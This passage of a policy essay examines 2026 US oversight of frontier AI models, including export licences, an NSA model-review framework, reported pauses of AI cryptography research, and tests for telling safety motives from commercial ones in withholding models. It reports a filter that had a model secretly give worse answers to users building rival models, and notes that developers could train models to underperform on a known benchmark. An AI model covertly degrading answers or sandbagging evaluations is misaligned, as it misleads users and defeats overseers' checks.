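The withdrawal left no judgment, no rule that binds other companies, and no official statement that the legal theory was wrong. Lutnick ended the licence requirement because Anthropic had satisfied him, and he kept the option of imposing it again. At the July hearing, Kessler said developers had learned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they skip the voluntary process in the June executive order.

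A warning like this can change developers' behaviour even if no court ever upholds it. A developer planning a release has to consider that BIS might force its product offline on a Friday evening, and that a lawsuit would take far longer than the company could wait. The rational response is to cooperate beforehand, as Anthropic has now promised to do. If every developer does so, BIS will never need to send another letter, and no judge will decide whether access to a model is an export.

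Mayer Brown considers two readings of the letter. On the narrow one, BIS was dealing with two models' unusual hacking abilities. On the broad one, it can require a license for any online AI service with foreign users, including the internal tools that foreign engineers use at American companies. The letter doesn't settle which is right, because it includes neither a capability threshold nor a description of the danger. Even the abandoned 2025 rule on weights had a threshold that developers could measure their models against.

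BIS could fix much of this without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, under which officials would publish the technical features that concern them so that developers could see whether their models qualified. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate these risks and for remedies in proportion to the findings. In urgent cases, a letter could still take effect at once if it stated the reason, exempted the developer's own staff and expired after a few weeks unless officials renewed it. Commerce had a good case for being able to act quickly against a dangerous flaw, but a much weaker one for leaving out the reason, because Anthropic had to know what the flaw was to fix it.

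## Voluntary government review of AI models and research

The voluntary process that Kessler warned developers not to skip was weeks old in July 2026, but the US government had tried something similar before. In 1981, academic cryptographers agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review their papers before publication. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own secrets, and published research on codes could affect both jobs.

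### Forty-six papers

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts the several years of quarrels that led to the agreement. In 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at one of its symposia might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for NSA. The institute held the symposium anyway, and some graduate students let their faculty advisers present their papers so that the universities would support them in court. NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

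The next dispute did involve official orders. The Patent Office told George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, that he would face a fine and two years in prison if he disclosed an encryption device he had invented. It gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

In 1980 NSA objected to two grant proposals before the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the dispute reached the front page of the New York Times. Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free of government restraint until then. NSF had agreed to consult NSA on such proposals, on the condition that it would not accept an objection without reasons. NSF eventually funded both researchers, but it asked one of them to submit any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while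 it reviewed them. The other worked at MIT, which negotiated different wording.

A nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, which included NSA's general counsel, then looked for a general solution. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy NSA needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

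Under the group's plan, NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. NSA was to return each one promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, three appointed by the president's science adviser and two by NSA's director. Authors and publishers could also decline to take part.

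By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through review, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. NSA saw a national security problem in two of them, and both cases ended in agreement. That is a good record for a scheme with no penalties. The scheme was also well designed, because NSA had to explain its decisions, an outside majority could overrule them, and authors kept the right to publish.

Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become a first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA worried that an author might publish a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, without waiting for the agency's view.

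The arrangement did not last as a general practice, probably because the conditions that made it workable disappeared. Wallerstein pointed out that only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them colleagues, and that NSA had the expertise to read everything they wrote. NSA expected private companies to draw many more researchers into cryptography. Voluntary review works much less well in a worldwide industry than among a small group of acquaintances, because newcomers have made no promise and have no reputation with the agency to protect. By the 1990s the government was relying on export licences instead, which led Daniel Bernstein to sue over his encryption program. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) still listed NSA's review of material for open meetings as a cause of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

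### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a test and a procedure.

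A classified benchmark measures AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting White House advisers and CISA, but the order does not make clear whether that means setting the threshold or ruling on each model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

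The procedure is a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, not before the public release, and the drafters set no limit on how long the partners' period may last. A developer could therefore give the government its 30 days and still restrict the model to partners for months, with officials helping to choose those partners.

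The drafters also wrote that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. But this statement covers only that section and leaves in place agencies' powers under other laws, including the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic that month. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue officials for treating the voluntary process as compulsory.

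Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made a different objection in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes. He wrote that the NSA labels a model as covered through a benchmark "you can't see or contest", and that only handing over access is optional. He is right about the label, but nothing in the order penalises a company whose model receives it, so the label matters only if officials, customers or insurers treat it as a warning.

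The White House called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. According to IAPP, the order's review period is shorter than the 90 days in an unsigned draft, which was a concession to developers.

### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

In late June, before the framework was ready, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed this to a source familiar with the matter and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and officials reportedly approved its customers one by one.

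This went beyond the order. The NSA's director was supposed to decide what was covered, but two White House offices made the request. The order let developers "collaborate" with officials on choosing partners, but here the government reportedly approved them. The benchmark meant to show which models needed such treatment was not due until August.

OpenAI could have refused the request, but Anthropic's models had been under an export order for nearly two weeks when it came, and any company could see what officials were able to do to a developer that had not satisfied them. OpenAI may also have agreed with the request, since it had already restricted some of its cyber models to vetted users. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct. This is a general difficulty with voluntary arrangements, because companies behave the same way whether they comply out of fear or agreement.

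The framework was finished by 3 August, two days after its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, and that industry partners would discuss the framework at the White House the next day. Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference that "we want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

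By 13 October the government had still not published the text. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5. If the framework requires developers to deal with Washington first or exclusively, British testers may get newer models late or not at all.

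In early December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why the administration keeps it secret, which suggests that the framework was still unpublished then. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He named no models or sources for this claim, and may have been counting the two Claude models and GPT-5.6. If officials have rejected others, their review is very close to the preclearance that the order expressly did not authorise.

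### The case for secrecy and the case for speed

There is a good argument for classifying the benchmark. If NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them while leaving its hacking skills intact, or stop just short of the threshold. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the questions which kinds of attack NSA finds hard, and therefore what it can already do.

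None of this applies to the framework, because a company does not learn how to attack a network by reading how to submit a model, how long officials may keep it, who sees it or how to dispute a finding. The government publishes comparable rules for export licences while keeping its intelligence about particular buyers secret, and could have done the same here.

Keeping the procedure secret also favours large companies. A developer that attended the August meeting presumably knows the terms and can build the review into its launch schedule, while a start-up or a university group has to guess. Few small developers are probably close to the threshold today, but the order's test depends on what a model can do, not on its size or cost. A small team that trained an existing open model to find software flaws might therefore reach it without knowing that the review process exists. The choice of trusted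 partners has a similar effect on customers, because a bank on the list can repair its systems with a tool that its smaller competitors don't yet have.

Supporters of faster review argue that delay erodes American companies' lead. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had given the government's side of the Anthropic dispute in mid-June, warned two weeks later that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's own strategy. Some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. If so, the draft's 90-day review would have used up the whole lead and a 30-day review uses up a third of it, but only if the developer does nothing else in that time. Developers usually have their own safety testing to finish before a launch, and the government can test alongside them, so the actual delay is probably shorter.

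Officials also like making requests because it is fast. They can ask a company to hold back a model the day they learn of a problem, without drafting a regulation or finding a statute that fits. But they can ask just as quickly when the problem is imaginary, and they don't have to write down their reasons.

### Weaknesses nobody has named

The next test of voluntary restraint came in cryptography and involved research as well as models. Until the autumn, Anthropic published what its models found. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round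 AES* reports that the company showed the work to the US government and industry partners before publishing it. Anthropic handled its November papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest standards, in much the same way.

The findings that caused the December dispute, by contrast, concern encryption that people use now, and nobody has published them. Much of what the public knows about them comes from officials and companies speaking on the record.

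On 2 December NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that NSA separately told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, NSA listed several cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that secure websites and sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

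On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those they use internally, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a request to stop research, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

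In a podcast interview released the next day, Sam Altman said that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make".

### What the unnamed sources add

The reports of a pause rely on anonymous sources. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked for the pauses. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the Times said the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

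VandeHei wrote that the companies had told officials they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. He did not know whether all of them had paused.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reprints the most detailed report, which came from Reuters. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at NSA's request, Google in November and, according to one of the two, Anthropic in October. The two people also said NSA had proposed rules to the companies that would require people in the industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give NSA a first look at any significant findings, and make it harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal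 requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) notes that nobody had previously reported Google's pause.

On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial could be true even if the agency had asked three companies to stop one kind of work.

The companies have confirmed that they are withholding the findings, consulting the government about disclosure, and limiting what customers can do. Several news organisations have reported a request to pause, and Altman's remarks are consistent with one, so there probably was a request in some form. Only two people, speaking to one news agency, have described the proposed rules on clearances and first looks, and NSA may change or drop them.

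If the Reuters account is right, NSA is proposing something much stricter than the review that cryptographers accepted in 1981.

| | Review of papers, 1981 | Framework under the June 2026 order | NSA's reported proposals, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials see | Finished manuscripts | Unreleased models | Significant findings, and perhaps who is allowed to work on them |
| When | While a journal considers the paper | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Before others see the findings |
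| Who decides | The author, after hearing NSA's view | NSA on whether a model is covered, the developer on whether to share it | Unknown |
| Reasons | As far as feasible | As officials think appropriate | Unknown |
| Appeal | Committee of five with an outside majority | None in the order | Unknown |
| Public terms | Yes | The order, but not the framework | No |

### Whether a pause makes sense

The companies have a strong case for withholding the methods. NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and replacing the encryption in millions of systems takes years. Publishing an attack would help everyone who holds stolen data, and the data's owners could do little about it in the short term. The withholding can also end once people have switched to new algorithms, because the methods will then be far less dangerous.

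Stopping the research is harder to justify. The best argument for it is that research that hasn't been done can't be stolen, and according to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. But better security would reduce that risk, and the pause doesn't stop foreign laboratories from doing the same work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

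Defenders also need to know which algorithms to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December. As he understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy. Others have guessed at which algorithms are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. A capable adversary may learn nearly as much from this sort of secrecy as from an announcement, while an ordinary company still doesn't know whether its systems are at risk. Soghoian fears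 that such a company will rush its upgrade and break something.

NSA is also an awkward choice to decide how much to disclose, because it would gain from keeping a weakness secret. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that open research on encryption threatened the agency's ability to read foreign messages, but that too much secrecy could also harm national security because commerce was coming to depend on good encryption. Commerce depends on it far more now. NSA did warn the public this time, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than the companies expected, so there is no sign that it delayed disclosing these findings.

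Asking for voluntary review is workable again because the research is concentrated. NSA needed the cooperation of a few dozen mathematicians in 1981 and needs that of three companies in 2026. Researchers elsewhere have not agreed to anything, but they may be affected. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to see their own work if it is classified. Even the Patent Office's order against Davida only stopped him from disclosing his invention, not from seeing it.

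Nobody has announced when the reported pause would end. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new algorithms in the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2035 to do the same, and a pause that waited for the slowest of them would outlast any lead American companies have today.

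## Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

The NSA would gain from keeping a cryptographic weakness secret, and an AI company may gain from keeping a model to itself. Outsiders rarely have direct evidence of why an organization withheld something, and one that gains from secrecy may still be right about the danger. Simple arithmetic shows when the gain from secrecy changes the decision.

### A threshold for withholding

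Let *p* be the probability that a release causes serious harm that would not otherwise happen, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the public benefit of the release. A decision-maker who cares only about the public should withhold the release when the expected harm, *pH*, exceeds *B*.

Suppose *H* is 100 and *B* is 10. The decider should then withhold whenever *p* is above 10%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* or *H* for a real release. If the decider also gains *G* by withholding, perhaps by keeping a product away from competitors, it withholds when *pH* + *G* > *B*. A gain of 5 halves the threshold to 5%.

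| What the decider counts | Withholds when | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm and all the benefit | 100*p* > 10 | 10% |
| The same, plus a private gain of 5 from withholding | 100*p* + 5 > 10 | 5% |
| All the benefit but only a quarter of the harm | 25*p* > 10 | 40% |
| A quarter of the harm, plus a private gain of 5 from withholding | 25*p* + 5 > 10 | 20% |
| All the harm, plus a private gain of 5 from releasing | 100*p* > 10 + 5 | 15% |

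Decision-makers read the safety exception too broadly when they gain privately from withholding, and too narrowly when they ignore part of the harm. The 40% threshold may help explain why NIH referred so few projects to the HHS panel. A pandemic would hurt everyone, but a delayed grant mainly hurts the agency and the scientists it funds, so an agency can read the exception too narrowly even without a financial motive.

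The two errors can also offset each other. A company that counts only a quarter of the harm and gains 5 by withholding still releases things it should withhold. With a gain of 7.5, it would reach the correct 10% threshold by accident.

A gain of 5 changes the decision only if *p* is between 5% and 10%. At 30%, a selfish company and a public-spirited one would both withhold, and at 1% both would release. Arguing about motives is therefore useful mainly when the evidence of danger is weak or disputed.

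Most people are less calculating than the arithmetic implies. Someone who would benefit from secrecy can estimate *p* at 11% when a neutral person would say 6%, without ever thinking about money. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company sincerely believes them, and that its safety policies also happen to suit its business. If that is right, knowing whether the company is sincere would not tell us whether its estimate is accurate.

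### When the danger has an expiry date

The benefit of withholding usually falls over time as other people develop the same thing. Suppose withholding prevents 2 units of harm a month and deprives the public of 1 unit of benefit a month, and others release something equivalent after six months. The first six months produce a net gain of 6 units. If the developer withholds for another year, the public loses 12, so the full 18 months do more harm than good even though the developer was right to start withholding.

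Suppose the developer also earns 1.5 units a month from exclusive access. Withholding would then leave it better off in all 18 months. A commercial interest can therefore have a large effect on when the hold ends even if it had no effect on the decision to withhold.

Estimates of how quickly others catch up in AI vary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who puts open models 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests.

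These gaps run only until a comparable model comes out, which may be well before an attacker can use it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A rival's model also does less to weaken the safety reason for a hold if it is behind an API with safeguards than if anyone can download and alter it. A developer could reasonably continue a hold for some months after the first rival catches up, but it should explain which attackers the hold still stops.

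### Who has to wait

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the consequences for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a model through distillation or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers act only if access is easy. Defenders include the many people who maintain software, often with little money.

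A developer chooses among four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. When access is restricted, adversaries and defenders each have a constant monthly chance of finding a substitute. In the baseline, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years.

After a year of restriction, about 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so an immediate release would have given more new capability to defenders than to adversaries. Commey proves that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Release may still be the worse policy, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes and would gain nearly the whole capability from it.

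The model also bears on how long a head start should last. Defenders benefit fully only if they install their protections before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at a rate *λ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of that is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With the baseline values (*μ* = 2.5, *λ* = 0.95), tripling the window from six to 18 months raises the success rate only from about 60% to about 72%, which is close to the maximum for any window.

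Yet the best policy in the baseline is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. That is much longer than this suggests, because delay in the full model also postpones casual misuse and the permanent loss of control over published weights. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. Open weights with safeguards perform almost as well in the baseline.

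The policy ranking changes with the inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the inputs, the share for controlled access varied from 8% to 32%. The percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

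Commey assumes that developers keep to the terms they announce, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights. Commey's most doubtful assumption is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, because a single open release reaches both on the same day. The values are illustrative, and Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders wait.

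The model is more useful for showing how a company's interests differ from the public's. Commey's private developer maximises profit minus its own share of the harm, and this produces the same two distortions as the threshold table. Controlled access brings in subscriptions, usage data and control over customers, whether or not it delays attackers. Open release can also be selfish, if it undercuts a competitor or sets a standard while other people bear the harm from misuse. For example, Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* urged Meta to open its new Muse model partly because free access would reduce what rival laboratories can charge.

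### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. DeepMind had published the code of AlphaFold 2, which other scientists adapted for new uses, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server.

Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, a peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, repeatedly asked for the code during the review and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine other scientists sent *Nature* a protest letter. The final version, later published, is *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024). GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. The protesters accepted that companies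 may profit from their inventions, but they objected to a journal lending its authority to claims that nobody could reproduce, and to journals enforcing their code policies unequally.

DeepMind consulted outside experts on biosecurity before releasing AlphaFold 3, but the biosecurity defence of withholding the code came mainly from Nature, which published the paper. According to an opinion article in Undark, Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity and ethical concerns were the reason for publishing without open code, though DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason. DeepMind had said that a web server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

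After the protest, DeepMind promised an open version within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only. Scientists who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval (Goddard 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Only academics could apply, according to a Nature news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

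These terms fit the commercial explanation better. A ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic from other drug companies but doesn't stop someone from designing a toxin. Requiring approval to get the weights could serve biosecurity, because it records who has them and excludes people with no academic post. But DeepMind could have offered the same arrangement in May. Between then and November, it announced no change in the risk, but more scientists complained.

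The biosecurity concern could still have been valid. An Undark writer called it understandable, but thought a paper without code belonged in a preprint or a company blog post. Nature could have tested the concern by asking DeepMind to let Dunbrack examine the program in confidence. Showing the code to one trusted reviewer would hardly have increased the risk of a biological attack, so biosecurity is a poor excuse for refusing him.

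### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026, outsiders quickly suggested commercial reasons. Stratechery gives the fullest account of them.

Anthropic was short of computing power for its existing customers, some of whom were complaining that Claude had got worse. A public release would have made the shortage worse, especially if flat-fee subscribers had used the new model heavily. By selling it to a small number of large companies, Anthropic used its scarce chips for customers who could pay for them.

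The limited release also made the model harder to copy. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. If cheap copies appeared soon after each new model, Anthropic might have to charge less for the original. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) reports that some analysts also suspect Anthropic limited the release to create excitement.

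Withholding a model also loses money. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* predicts that if AI companies kept their best models to build their own products, their API revenue would probably collapse as they prepared to go public. Anthropic therefore probably gained on balance from withholding while it was short of chips, and would have lost on balance later. Commercial motives could explain a short hold about as well as the safety motive does.

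The evidence about the danger is more useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, including a significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks.

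Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were using credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited and had already been checked with other AI tools.

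The security company AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. However, its researchers gave the models the relevant sections of code, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs itself. This is a large practical difference, because most of the work is finding those sections.

Anthropic said that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous best model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that the company did not say how often Mythos wrongly reported a flaw in its unfiltered results, so outsiders couldn't tell how much skilled help an attacker would still need. The essay nonetheless treats the hold as evidence that Anthropic was serious.

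The public evidence therefore supports withholding the model because of its skill at exploiting flaws, and a neutral decision-maker would probably have done the same in April. The evidence is weaker for the claim that defenders needed exclusive access to find flaws, since they could have found many with models already on sale. Even critics partly agree. Stratechery supported using Mythos to fix software before attackers had similar tools. Stimson Center wrote that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but it opposes lasting restriction because that concentrates power in a few companies and agencies.

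#### One week in June

The end of the hold gives more reason to doubt the safety explanation than its start does. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5, which Axios reported was twice the price of its Opus models.

Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it gave up much of the precision by accepting overly broad filters. That is a plausible way to solve the problem in a week, particularly if the filters were nearly finished when Anthropic published the earlier statement. A sceptic would say instead that the standard changed when there was money to be made. The technical explanation doesn't account for why the company told the public that nobody had such safeguards a few days before announcing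 its own.

#### A filter against building rivals

Anthropic mixed safety and competition most openly in another of Fable's restrictions. In the system card, quoted by Stratechery, the company said it would use a filter to limit the model's help with developing advanced language models, because Fable might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic said the filter would also enforce its existing terms, which prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models.

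When a customer asked for this kind of help, Fable would give worse answers without telling them, instead of openly handing the request to another model. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible handover to Opus 4.8.

One real advantage of hiding a restriction is that evasive users aren't alerted when the filter detects them. But it also misleads honest researchers, who may trust a bad result without knowing that the model deliberately performed poorly. Anthropic dropped the secrecy quickly, which suggests that it didn't consider secrecy essential to safety. The restriction remained, and it still protects the company from competitors whether or not it slows dangerous development.

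### Chip licences for a share of the revenue

A government can also have a financial interest in a safety exception, and with AI chips it stood to gain from allowing sales. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits, but officials cited the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers.

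That summer the Trump administration changed its mind. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of certain chips to China, and Trump said publicly that he had first asked for 20%. Officials also argued on strategic grounds that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Critics of the payments said that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that export law prohibits charging for licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule on the payments.

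In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's share to 25%. The following month, as Commey notes, Commerce replaced its presumption against licensing H200-class chips for eligible buyers in China and Macau with a case-by-case review. A new 25% tariff on such chips let the government collect its share as they passed through the United States. Guidance in May 2026 still kept the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China.

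Giving the US Treasury 15% of the revenue from H20 sales doesn't change what the chip can do in a Chinese military laboratory, so the payment could not have made it safer to sell in August than in April. If it was safe enough in August, officials had probably stretched the safety exception in April, unless something else had changed in between. Better Chinese chips could have lowered the marginal risk, for example, or officials could have decided that the strategic argument for selling was stronger than they had thought. Either change would justify a licence without a payment.

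The government can fairly reply that the money goes to the public and so counts as a benefit of the sale, but that reasoning would justify selling almost anything at a high enough price. In the illustrative arithmetic, a payment worth 5 raises the threshold for withholding from 10% to 15%, so officials would approve some sales they would have refused on security grounds alone. The greater harm is probably to the credibility of later refusals, because foreign governments and companies now have a reason to ask whether officials object to the sale or the price.

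### Signs outsiders can look for

Outsiders can observe how a hold works, but not the motives of the person who decided on it. Three questions can help them tell safety reasons from commercial ones, though each can give the wrong answer.

A hold justified by safety should end when the risk does. It is suspicious if the hold continues after others have published the same thing, or if it ends without any change in the danger, as DeepMind's did. Outsiders will have a date to check in Anthropic's case, because it predicted that rivals would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months. The early end of that range falls in December 2026, which would be a good time for Anthropic to say whether they do and what that means for the abilities it still restricts.

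The date a company stops withholding a model can be misleading evidence of its motive. Once a rival sells an equivalent model, withholding often no longer improves safety and also loses the company customers, so even a company with purely commercial motives may release its model promptly. The date a company starts withholding models is no easier to interpret. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that some observers linked the industry's shift to secrecy with models becoming economically useful. But models became more dangerous as they became more useful, so the safety and commercial explanations both predict secrecy at about the same time.

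**Does the hold cover paying customers?** If the thing itself is dangerous, buying it shouldn't make it safe. The chip licences do badly on this test. Anthropic sold its Glasswing partners a model it called too dangerous for the public, but there was also a safety reason to give them access, since they maintained much of the software that needed fixing. Paying customers are often easier to identify and monitor as well. A better test is whether someone with the same need but less money can get access, such as a volunteer who maintains important free software. Anthropic's credits and donations helped some of these people, but Schneier on Security argued that 50 companies could not replace the expertise of the wider research community, including specialists in medical devices and industrial control systems.

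A company can refuse to sell access and still have a commercial reason for withholding it. DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 excluded all commercial users, however much they might have paid, and that exclusion protected its sister company's business.

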